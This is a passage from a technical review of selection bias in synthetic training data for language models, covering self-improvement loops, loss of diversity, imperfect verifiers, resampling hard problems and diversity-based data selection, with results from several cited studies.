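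This calculation applies best to a loop in which the model writes both the prompts and the answers. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model that generates its own instructions without constraints tends to over-sample skills it already has, so the data drifts towards easy material. The paper's remedy is to infer which skills the model lacks from its failures and generate new instructions for those skills.

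Many loops reuse the same prompts in every round, so the hard ones are always available. The bias then grows only if the ratio of the model's success rate on easy prompts to its success rate on hard prompts increases. In the earlier example, the model answered 90% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones correctly, and 10% of the kept responses were to hard prompts. If training raises the two rates to 95% and 20%, the hard share rises to 17%. If the rates instead become 95% and 5%, the hard share falls to 5%. The bias therefore need not compound in such a loop, and only experiments can show whether it does.

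### Hard problems in self-generated data

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, ran this kind of loop on mathematics problems with four base models. They first trained each model on the solutions supplied with the datasets. In each later round, the model attempted every problem several times, a filter kept the solutions with the right final answer, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them.

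With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the models performed worse after the loop than after training on the supplied solutions. With more attempts, most of the improvement came in the first round and progress stopped after the third. The self-generated solutions were shorter than the supplied ones and had lower perplexity, and a smaller share of them were for problems from the higher levels of MATH.

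Ding and colleagues tested whether the missing problems caused the plateau by adding the supplied solution whenever every attempt at a problem had failed. This improved the results for every model and every number of attempts. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of balance across problems, because the added solutions also contained reasoning the model could not produce itself.

*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the same effect in models that reason about images and text. Over five rounds, Qwen2-VL-7B generated solutions to about 8,000 mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The problems were spread fairly evenly across the levels, but the easiest level supplied 51.1% of the correct solutions and the hardest only 1.5%.

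They also found that the share of kept data from problems the model always solved grew, while the share from problems it solved in only one of four attempts shrank. They call this a Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer. This trend alone doesn't prove that the model was neglecting hard problems, because a model that learned to solve them reliably would produce the same pattern.

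The lengths of the solutions are better evidence of a problem. Solutions to the easiest problems stayed about as long as before, but those to the hardest shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens. In the first round the hardest problems had the longest solutions, and by the fifth they had the shortest. The filter checked only the final answer, so it could keep a lucky guess with almost no reasoning. In a related experiment, the model corrected its own failed attempts. Its average score rose from 42.9 to 44.2 when the filter also removed answers without any reasoning.

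Despite this bias, the loop with 16 attempts per problem raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 23.7 to 43.7 on new problems from the same dataset.

### Guidance and rebalancing

Ding and colleagues' remedy, Guided Self-Improvement, gives the model help on any problem it solves in fewer than half of its attempts. They tried four kinds of help: the final answer, the full solution, a larger Llama model's comments on a failed attempt, and the first steps of the solution, with more steps revealed after further failures. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The familiar tests come from the three datasets used in the loop, and the other tests come from three different datasets.

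| Method | Attempts | Problems solved | Familiar tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied solutions only | – | – | 37.3 | 38.7 |
| Plain loop, 8 attempts per problem | 240,000 | 69% | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| Up to 128 attempts on hard problems | 1,260,000 | 89% | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Final answer | 310,000 | 99% | 38.7 | 40.2 |
| Full solution | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1 | 41.1 |
| Comments from a larger model | 310,000 | 97% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
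| First steps of the solution | 320,000 | 90% | 41.6 | 41.3 |

Revealing the first steps worked best on both sets of tests, although it left more problems unsolved than the other kinds of help. How the model reaches a solution therefore seems to matter, as well as how many problems it solves. When Ding and colleagues showed the model a full solution, it often skipped steps when writing its own. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning written to justify a known answer makes poor training data.

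Guidance also has an advantage over the plain loop because it keeps giving the model some of the content of the supplied solutions. After the first round of training, the plain loop uses those solutions only to check final answers. The comparison shows that guidance uses existing solutions efficiently, but developers who don't have solutions can't use most of these methods.

Guo, Xi and colleagues tested four other methods. Two of them, clipping and padding, need no further generation. Clipping keeps at most four correct solutions per problem, and padding repeats the correct solutions until every solved problem appears equally often. Resampling makes one extra attempt for each failed attempt, and guided resampling restarts the model from intermediate steps of its own correct solutions. The table shows each method's best round with 16 attempts per problem. The averages include two tests from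 outside the training dataset.

| Method | Qwen2-VL-7B, same dataset | Qwen2-VL-7B, average | InternVL2.5-4B, same dataset | InternVL2.5-4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.66 | 41.36 | 66.75 | 50.57 |
| Clipping | 45.92 | 42.43 | 64.74 | 48.99 |
| Padding | 47.05 | 42.56 | 71.64 | 51.86 |
| Resampling | 43.41 | 41.96 | 64.99 | 49.46 |
| Guided resampling | 47.68 | 43.94 | 67.63 | 50.03 |

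For Qwen2-VL-7B, guided resampling scored 4.02 points higher than the plain loop on the same dataset and 2.58 points higher on average. For InternVL2.5-4B, only padding had a higher average than the plain loop. With eight attempts per problem, all four methods had higher averages than the plain loop for both models. Rebalancing therefore probably helps, but less reliably than the Qwen results suggest.

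Padding reduced the easiest level's share of Qwen's data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. The hardest level remained far below a fifth because padding can only repeat existing solutions. Guided resampling has the same limit, since it starts from a correct solution.

Removing the easy problems was a poor substitute. When Guo, Xi and colleagues dropped every problem that Qwen always solved, its final score on the same dataset was 41.8, compared with 43.0 for the plain loop.

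### Loss of variety in language

Repeatedly training on generated text can also make a model's writing less varied. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, OPT-350M, on human-written stories. They had it write new stories from the same prompts, trained a fresh copy of the model on those, and continued for six rounds. They ran similar loops for news summaries and scientific abstracts, but diversity fell most for stories.

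The share of three-word sequences that were distinct, a measure of variety in wording, was 70.6% for human stories, 44.2% for the first model's stories, and 38.6% for the sixth model's. Most of the loss therefore occurred when the model was first trained on human writing, before it was trained on any generated data. Variety in sentence structure fell mostly during the repeated rounds of training on generated data, from 4.23 to 1.96 on the paper's scale, compared with 4.84 for human stories. Variety in meaning hardly changed.

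These loops had no filter. In a further test with stories, Guo, Shang and colleagues used a classifier to score each text's acceptability as English and discarded the lowest 20% in every round. Filtering made the decline in variety significantly worse. They point out that quality filters tend to favour common and less inventive text. They did not compare the filter with discarding a random 20%, so the smaller dataset may account for part of the difference.

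The generation settings also acted as a selection step. To generate stories, the researchers used a low temperature and excluded the least likely words, which removes rare wording before any filter runs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends avoiding very conservative settings for this reason.

### Reward rises as variety falls

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, explain mathematically why a selected loop loses variety. In each round the model produces $K$ outputs at a time, and a person or reward model picks one of them for the next training set. The chance of picking an output $x$ with reward $r(x)$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If $K$ is very large and the model learns the selected data perfectly, its distribution changes from $p_t$ to

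$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{m_t},$$

where $m_t$ is the average of $e^{r}$ over the outputs in round $t$. This is the acceptance formula again, with an acceptance rate proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If $v_t$ is the variance of $e^r$, it follows that

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \frac{v_t}{m_t}.$$

The average reward, measured this way, rises as long as outputs differ in reward. The improvement in each round depends on how much they differ, and repeated filtering removes those differences. For example, if easy examples have $e^r=2$ and hard ones have $e^r=1$, then starting from an even mix, the average rises from 1.5 to 1.67 to 1.8, approaching 2, while the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.22 to 0.16, approaching zero.

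Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for any $K \geq 2$. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, and their proportions relative to one another don't change. So if a perfect verifier gives every correct answer to a question the same reward, the loop removes the wrong answers and keeps the original mix of correct ones. If a judge slightly prefers one style, that style eventually replaces all the others.

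Real datasets are finite, so rare answers can also disappear by chance. A correct method that appears in one of every 1,000 solutions will be missing from a random sample of 500 about 61% of the time. A model that only reproduced its training data would then never use that method again.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with a model that generates small images of ten kinds, such as airplanes and cats. In one experiment, the filter favoured images that a classifier could identify with confidence, regardless of kind. The numbers of each kind became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others.

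### Biased verifiers

Filtering can also prevent collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that in an unfiltered loop with no fresh real data, generating more examples can at best keep the error near its starting level. A filter can reduce the error below that level because it adds outside information, such as known answers or the judgment of a stronger model.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if the verifier is slightly wrong. The model estimates a set of numbers, and the verifier accepts generated data that is close enough to its own estimate of them. In the first round, filtering reduces random error but may add bias, so it helps if the verifier is accurate and enough data passes. Over many rounds, as the amount of accepted data grows, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's. A stricter verifier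 speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the end point.

Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 8, and the verifier's estimate is 11. If each round halves the distance between the two estimates by moving the model's, the model's estimates are 8, 9.5, 10.25 and 10.63, approaching 11. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1, so a developer who stopped after two rounds would see only the improvement.

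Yi and colleagues also found early gains followed by a plateau in experiments. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. The verifier was trained on 60,000 real images. The generator's best score on a standard measure of distance from real images was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without filtering, the retrained generator deteriorated badly. With weaker verifiers, performance plateaued early or declined.

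The researchers selected the top tenth of images separately for each digit to keep the easiest digits from dominating the selection. They believe the verifier still rejected too many of the images that were hard to generate, and that this contributed to the plateau.

A filter can also change during the loop. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a judge that inferred its own criteria from each conversation and was repeatedly retrained on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer outputs in every round and eventually rejected nearly everything. A developer who lets the judge learn from the loop therefore needs some fixed examples with known verdicts to check it against.

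### How much reference data a loop needs

Reference data comes from outside the loop, such as from people or from the original model. In the example with an acceptance ratio of 2 to 1, suppose each round's training data combines filtered examples with reference data that is half easy and half hard. The easy share then settles at 82% if a fifth of the training data is reference data, 64% if half is, and 52% if nine tenths is, instead of approaching 100%. Reference data prevents the complete loss of hard examples, but a small amount leaves most of the bias in place.

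Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop whose filter picks one of $K$ outputs stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if filtered data makes up less than $1/K$ of the training set. This holds because the filter can multiply the share of any output by at most $K$. The limit is half of the training set for a filter that picks the better of two outputs, and a sixteenth for one that picks the best of 16. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop with less reference data may still be stable. In the image experiment, the ten kinds of image stayed roughly equal in share when a third of the data was filtered and the rest was real, and the average reward still rose.

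The evidence from text is less encouraging. Guo, Shang and colleagues added new human-written stories in each round, amounting to about a fifth of the training data, but this only slightly slowed the loss of variety.

The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to keep each of four kinds of image, out of ten, at 8% or more of a model's output. When reference data made up half of the training data and was drawn equally from all ten kinds, all four fell below 8%. When it made up only a third but was chosen to protect those four, they ended at between 8.4% and 11.3%. A developer who first finds out which examples a filter tends to lose can therefore use less reference data.

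### Changing preferences and several models

Wei and colleagues also allow people's preferences to change as they see more of a model's output. If people come to like what the model produces, a small initial advantage can reinforce itself. In their simulation without reference data, a starting preference for airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and a starting preference for cats led the model towards cats. With 90% reference data, both starting points led to nearly equal shares. The preferences came from a formula, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly real people's tastes would change.

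Models also learn from one another's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes two image models, one with a filter that favoured warm colours and the other with a filter that favoured cool colours. At first, half of each model's training data was real. Adding more filtered images to the first model's data made its output warmer when at most 30% of its generated data came from the second model. When the second model supplied a larger share, adding filtered images made the first model's output less warm, because many of those images reflected the opposite preference.

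### Comparison with real development

These theories mostly assume that a model reproduces its training data exactly and that the filter never changes. Language models can generalise, so training on easy problems may help them solve harder ones. Developers also tend to change their prompts, filters and teacher models between rounds, and some remove tasks that a model solves reliably, which works against a bias towards easy examples. The experiments used small models by current standards, and the largest losses of variety came from loops with no reference data.

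Restarting from the original base model in each round, as a developer might do to avoid accumulated damage, did not prevent the plateau in either study of mathematics problems. The loop can also arise unintentionally. Ferbach and colleagues point to JourneyDB, a public dataset containing only generated images that users had chosen to enlarge. A developer who trains on such a dataset inherits the users' selection but has no record of the rejected images, so they can't calculate an acceptance rate for any kind of image.

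## Sampling more on hard cases and repairing failures

A developer can keep more hard examples without lowering a filter's standard. The simplest way is to have the model attempt hard cases more times. Another is to have it correct its failed attempts, which may take fewer tries. Both methods use extra computing time and can waste it on cases that are faulty rather than hard.

### Two sampling rules from 2024

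After finding so few hard problems in MetaMathQA, Tong and colleagues tested two rules for collecting correct answers. Under the equal rule, a model attempts each problem until it has 40 correct answers. Under the proportional rule, the number of correct answers is proportional to how often the model fails, up to 192 for the hardest problems. A problem that the model fails a quarter of the time gets 48 correct answers, and one that it fails three quarters of the time gets 144.

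They used DeepSeekMath-7B-RL to answer the training problems from MATH and GSM8K, then trained four base models on the results. For comparison, they built a dataset of the same size, about 590,000 examples, by ordinary rejection sampling with the same number of attempts at each problem. The last two columns of the table show the average gain over ordinary sampling on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | MATH, ordinary | MATH, proportional | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, proportional | Average gain, equal | Average gain, proportional |
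|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 45.5 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.7 | 46.6 | 81.7 | 81.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 53.6 | 88.2 | 86.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1 | 56.1 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The proportional rule helped on the harder MATH problems but slightly lowered every model's score on GSM8K's school arithmetic. The equal rule did not lower GSM8K scores. Both rules improved the two stronger models by only about a point, and Tong and colleagues suspect that those models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. If so, adding new problems would help more than adding new answers to old ones.

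When Tong and colleagues added one correct answer for each hard problem that had none in the ordinary dataset, scores on MATH hardly improved, so one was not enough. Easy problems needed far fewer answers, but in small datasets the proportional rule could leave some with none. Guaranteeing each easy problem at least one answer raised the GSM8K score by about eight points.

The main drawback is that both rules require many attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the equal rule requires about 4,000 attempts at it and the proportional rule about 19,000. Tong and colleagues generated about 150 million answers in total, which took 160 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor. More than 95% of the problems reached their targets. Reaching 90% would have taken only about 5 million answers under the equal rule and somewhat more than 15 million under the proportional one. They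 suggest that aiming for 85% or 90% might work nearly as well.

### Attempts in stages

Later methods make more attempts on the harder problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes sampling in rounds, for instance two attempts at every problem, then 10 at each unsolved one, then 100 at each that remains. In the earlier example of 500 easy prompts with a 90% success rate and 500 hard ones with a 10% success rate, these three rounds would take about 20,000 attempts and leave practically no prompt without a correct response. Giving every prompt 44 attempts would take 44,000 and still leave about 1% of the hard ones unsolved.

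Staged sampling can overcorrect, however. If the developer kept every correct response in this example, two thirds of them would be to hard prompts. About half of the dataset would come from the roughly 140 prompts for which the first 12 attempts all failed. Those prompts were no harder than the other hard prompts, and the early attempts at them failed by chance. Limiting the number of responses kept per prompt avoids this.

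Extra attempts also help in reinforcement learning, since GRPO provides no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails. *DARE* (2026) gives easy prompts 4 attempts and hard ones 16. It trained a Qwen mathematics model faster and to higher accuracy than rival methods did, but it also adds hints to hard prompts, so the extra attempts may not explain all of the improvement.

### Telling the model what went wrong

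Repeating the same request makes no use of what the failed attempt could reveal. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead returns a failed record to the language model and identifies the error. In one experiment, a causal model of intensive care patients sampled a set of facts about an imaginary patient. A language model wrote these up as text, and a verifier then extracted the facts from the text and compared them with the originals. If the text said the patient had no fever but the facts included a temperature of 39°C, the language model received that correction and tried again, up to ten attempts in all.

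Models fail more often on unusual combinations of facts because they tend to write more probable ones instead. A model asked to describe a person with a high income and low spending may describe a big spender. Cheng and colleagues therefore divided the records into typical and atypical by how probable their facts were. The table shows the share of records that passed within a given number of attempts.

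| Model and records | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, typical | 82% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, atypical | 18% | 55% | 72% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, typical | 55% | 72% | 81% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B, atypical | 5% | 18% | 35% | 58% |

Overall, the larger model succeeded on the first attempt for 66% of the records, which implies that about a quarter of the records were atypical. If a developer kept only the records that passed on the first attempt, the atypical share would fall from 25% to about 7%. After ten attempts, it would recover to about 23%. For the smaller model, the share would fall to about 3% and recover to about 18%.

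Some of this recovery would have happened without feedback. If each of the larger model's attempts at an atypical record independently had an 18% chance of success, 45% of those records would pass within three attempts and 86% within ten. By this comparison, feedback mainly helped the larger model succeed sooner. For the smaller model, only 40% of the records would pass within ten independent attempts, compared with the actual 58%. The comparison probably understates the benefit of feedback, because some atypical records are harder than others and repeated attempts without feedback would keep failing on the harder ones.

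Cheng and colleagues prove that the mix of accepted records approaches the original mix as the number of attempts grows, provided that every record has some minimum chance of passing on the first attempt. They acknowledge that this chance may be extremely small for very unusual records, so a realistic number of attempts reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

### Logging and reweighting

Cheng and colleagues also log every record that still fails after the last attempt, so a developer can see which kinds are missing and try another way to generate them. Adding three verified atypical records of the same kind to the prompt raised the smaller model's final success rate on atypical records from 58% to 74%.

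Another option is to send an atypical record to the 70B model after the 8B model has failed on it three times. Cheng and colleagues report that this made the large model's share of the work about 11 times cheaper. To get that figure, they assume that 6% of records are atypical, which doesn't fit their own success rates. If 25% were atypical, about four times as many records would need the large model.

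The log also provides the acceptance rates needed to weight the kept examples as Zadrozny proposed. With the 70B model's first-attempt rates, each atypical record would have a weight of 3.7 and each typical record a weight of 0.8, which would restore the atypical share to 25%.

But weighting adds no information. Of the 1,000 original records, only 45 atypical ones pass at the first attempt, and weighting makes the model learn more intensively from those same 45. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 660 kept records are equivalent to only about 430 equally weighted ones. If the 45 are the least unusual of the atypical records, weighting makes them represent cases they don't resemble. Weighting also can't restore a kind of record that never passes, because there are no examples of it to weight.

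*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar weighting during training. In basic reinforcement learning from right and wrong answers, the update for each problem adds up the contributions of the correct attempts and divides by the number of attempts. This method divides by the number of correct attempts instead. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the weight on improving that problem becomes

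$$w(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p},$$

where $T$ is roughly the number of attempts. With 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time gets about seven times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. GRPO gives those two problems equal weight.

The paper compares the two methods by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The new method matched or beat GRPO on all four main tests. In seven of eight comparisons, models trained with the new method were also more likely than the original model to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, whereas GRPO tended to reduce that chance.

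A problem with no correct attempt still contributes nothing to the update, whatever the weighting. However, as training went on, the new method produced at least one correct attempt on more of the training problems than GRPO did. A model that learns more from the hard problems it sometimes solves may later solve others.

### Reworking a failed solution

For mathematics, a verifier can usually detect only that the final answer is wrong, not where the reasoning failed. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (Aichberger, Goliński et al., 2026) therefore looks for a promising step to replace. It splits a failed solution into steps and scores each step by how improbable its words were to the model, divided by the step's position, so that early, uncertain steps rank highest. The model then replaces a high-ranking step with a different idea and finishes the solution from there.

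The test used 6,200 problems that Llama 3.1 8B had failed on its most likely attempt. With up to eight new solutions per problem, the method recovered 2,971 of them, compared with 2,168 for eight fresh attempts. It used 39% more computation per problem attempted, but about the same amount per problem recovered.

The prompt includes the correct answer when the model writes the replacement step, but not when it finishes the solution. This is a concern because reasoning that a model writes to justify a known answer makes poor training data. However, the method also helped without the answer in a smaller test on MATH problems, where it recovered 158 problems without the answer and 170 with it, compared with 148 for resampling the same steps. As with Guided Self-Improvement, keeping the sound beginning of a solution seems to help.

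Models trained on the recovered solutions scored higher than models trained on fresh attempts in all six comparisons, by margins of under half a point to five points. However, each method had one training run, and the new method also supplied more training examples. Aichberger and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint for each test using that test's scores, which inflates the results for every method. The evidence that the method recovers more problems is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it trains a better model.

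### Flawed responses that pass

More attempts also give flawed responses more chances to pass. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experts check mathematics solutions that a verifier had accepted, and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. The experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions to be wrong when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. A large Qwen judge marked only 12.6% as wrong in the last group, so a developer who relied on it to audit the data would miss most of the errors there.

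The reason is similar to the one given earlier for distrusting hard examples that pass an imperfect verifier. If a model solves a problem soundly with probability $\alpha$, and the verifier accepts all sound solutions and a share $\epsilon$ of flawed ones, then the flawed share of accepted solutions is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon$ at 2%, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is 2% for a problem the model solves half the time, 15% for one it solves a tenth of the time, and 66% for one it solves 1% of the time. Extra attempts don't change these percentages, but they bring in more problems of the last kind, where most accepted solutions are wrong. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) makes a related argument about reward models, that the chance of accepting a bad response to a hard prompt at first grows with the number of samples.

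The harm to the trained model was less clear. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. It averaged 21.7 on five tests when the pairs came from two attempts per problem and 20.7 when they came from 16, but two Qwen3 models did slightly better with 16. When every Llama training set had 5,000 pairs, the number of attempts made almost no difference.

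They then replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". With 16 attempts, the model found a solution that matched the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. Even so, after four rounds of training, the model with 16 attempts scored 19.1 and the one with two scored 12.7. Having more correct examples evidently mattered more than avoiding false ones.

Rao and colleagues' own method makes two attempts and, if both fail, gives the model a failed solution and the correct answer and asks for a correction. To catch reasoning that merely justifies the answer, they remove the final answer from the corrected solution, have the model finish it again, and keep the correction only if the model reaches the right answer from the reasoning alone. The method scored 22.2 with the original reference answers and 20.4 with the corrupted ones. With the original answers, the score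 fell to 21.0 without the check, and to 18.0 when the model was given the correct answer but not its failed solution. The gain over simply making two attempts was only half a point, about the size of the variation between runs, but the method took roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time that 16 attempts did.

### Sorting the examples that always fail

Before sampling hundreds of attempts at an example, a developer should check that it has a valid answer. *ZenGen* (2026) describes a way to check generated questions about social situations, such as what a character in a story believes. The model being trained answers each question several times, with the options in a different order each time. *ZenGen* treats questions the model always gets wrong as either difficult or defective. A stronger model then reviews every question the first model got wrong at least once and classifies it as answerable,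 wrongly labelled, ambiguous, contradictory or missing information.

The developers also look for shortcuts in questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. They remove the story, the question or the options and test the model again. If it still answers correctly without the story, for example, the question doesn't test understanding of the story. They repair and retest questions that are defective, too easy or open to shortcuts, up to a set number of times. The final training set contains the hard questions that passed the check for a valid answer.

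This is better than discarding every question the model always fails, but it depends on the stronger model's judgment. If the stronger model can't solve a question either, it may wrongly label the question ambiguous. A repair can also impose one official answer on a situation that people reasonably see in different ways.

The pattern of wrong answers can also help identify why a model fails a problem. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that a model gave many different wrong answers to some of the mathematics problems it often failed, and nearly the same wrong answer every time to others. If the wrong answers agree, either the model has a consistent misconception or the reference answer is wrong, and a person has only one disputed answer to check. If they vary, the problem may be hard or may lack necessary information.

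An example that passes only after many attempts may still be flawed. If a verifier accepts 2% of flawed responses, a problem that the model never solves correctly has an 8% chance of producing at least one accepted response in four attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Developers should therefore have people check a sample of the examples that took many attempts to pass. Problems with no accepted response are worth storing because a stronger model may solve them later, as GPT-5 did with many of DeepSeek-R1's failures in X-Coder.

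## Selecting for diversity and usefulness

Extra attempts and repairs often give a developer more valid examples than the training budget allows. The rule for choosing among them can introduce its own selection bias, even if every example is correct.

### Clusters, distances and quotas

Most diversity rules first turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups texts with similar embeddings.

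Suppose a developer has eight valid examples in three clusters and can keep three. A judge has scored each one out of 10.

| Cluster | Scores |
|---|---|
| Recipes | 9.5, 9.3, 9.2, 9.0 |
| Tax questions | 8.8, 8.1 |
| Dialect poems | 7.9, 7.0 |

Ranking by score alone keeps three recipes. A quota of one example per cluster keeps the best recipe, the best tax question and the best poem, and lowers the mean score only from 9.3 to 8.7. A distance rule can give the same result without fixed clusters. The developer works down the ranking and skips any example too similar to one already chosen.

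Another approach trades quality against coverage. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, measure how well a chosen set $A$ represents the whole pool $V$ by

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a, v),$$

where $\text{sim}(a,v)$ is the similarity of two embeddings. Each example in the pool contributes its similarity to the closest chosen example. Their method, QDIT, adds one example at a time, always the one with the highest value of

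$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{increase in } d + \alpha \times \text{quality}.$$

If similarity in the example above is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the first recipe raises $d$ by 4, a second recipe adds nothing, and the first tax question or poem adds 2. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the method keeps one example from each cluster. When $\alpha$ is 0.7, it keeps two recipes and a tax question, because the second recipe scores 6.51 at the last step and the best poem scores 6.13. A diversity rule can still drop a small cluster with low scores, and those scores may partly reflect the judge's preferences.

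### Quality, diversity and complexity

*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) defines quality as how correct and relevant the examples are for a target task, diversity as how widely they cover the possible examples, and complexity as how difficult they are or how many parts they combine. It concludes that quality mainly helps a model with tasks like those in its training data, diversity mainly helps with unfamiliar tasks, and a suitable level of complexity helps with both.

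Quality and diversity often conflict, because strict filtering leaves fewer, more similar examples. The survey found almost no research on how complexity trades off against quality or diversity. It also cites several experiments in which more diverse data gave worse results, so its conclusions don't always hold.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether diversity helps most where a model is weakest. They trained LLaMA 7B on small selections from five datasets and compared its answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. The table shows results for the 10% of test prompts with the lowest reward-model scores. A score of 1 in the table means as many wins as losses.

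| Dataset | Random | Quality only | Quality and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Mixed | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Alpaca | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Dolly | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Selecting for diversity as well as quality improved the score on four of the five datasets. The average gain over selecting by quality alone was 6.3% on the prompts with the weakest answers, modestly higher than the 4.2% gain on all prompts. The prompts with the weakest answers were hard as measured by a reward model, but not necessarily rare.

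A version of the method that took equal numbers from every cluster did only slightly worse on average, but often much worse on the weakest prompts. Bukharin and colleagues note that some clusters may consist of poor examples, and under a quota the developer has to take some of them. If both poems in the earlier example were faulty, a quota would still admit one. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum standard first and leaving a quota unfilled when too few examples meet it.

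### Distance between texts and difference in substance

Embeddings may group texts by topic when the reasoning matters more. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prismatic Synthesis* with two sets of generated mathematics problems. For the first set, the generator imitated problems from a pool of 10,000 and used 100 personas (descriptions of imaginary people) to vary the topic and wording. For the second, it used a pool of 100 problems and 10,000 personas. The first set therefore had more varied reasoning, and the second had more varied topics.

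A model trained on 10,000 problems from the first set scored 54.8 on unfamiliar tests, compared with 38.2 for a model trained on the same number from the second. However, the second set scored higher on the embedding measure of diversity, at 24.5 to 22.0, so a developer who relied on that measure would have chosen the set that produced the weaker model.

Jung and colleagues instead compare gradients. An example's gradient describes how a small change to each of a model's parameters would affect its error on that example. They calculate the gradients with a small language model and measure diversity by

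$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation in the $i$-th independent direction. Four directions with equal shares give a score of 4. If one direction has 97% and three others have 1% each, the score is only about 1.2.

This measure ranked the two sets correctly. Across many datasets of 100,000 problems, its rank correlation with performance on unfamiliar tests was 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the embedding measure. Embeddings are therefore a useful but rough guide to diversity. On familiar tests, dataset size mattered more than diversity, which fits the survey's conclusion.

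Other measures have similar problems. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found that measures of variety in wording correlated weakly with performance, and that measures based on distance were often inaccurate for datasets with redundant examples. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.97 between its diversity score and accuracy across seven sets of generated arithmetic problems. However, the sets were generated from different numbers of GSM8K training problems, which could affect accuracy in ways other than through diversity.

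### Combining scores from several models with clusters

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, used a public collection of 100,000 instructions, each with answers from 19 models and scores from reward models. They rated each instruction on difficulty, separability and stability. Difficulty is high if the average score is low, separability is the variance of the scores, and stability measures how consistently the larger models in a family score higher than the smaller ones.

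Separability may help to tell hard instructions from faulty ones, because widely varying scores suggest that at least some models gave a good answer.

CrowdSelect combines the three ratings, sorts the instructions into 10 clusters and takes the same number of top-rated instructions from each. It pairs each instruction with its highest-scoring answer. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct after training on 1,000 examples. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and Arena-Hard scores come from comparisons with a base model's answers.

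| Selection | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.36 | 74.8 |
| Random within 10 clusters | 6.44 | 80.9 |
| Random within 30 clusters | 6.72 | 83.2 |
| CrowdSelect | 7.10 | 85.5 |

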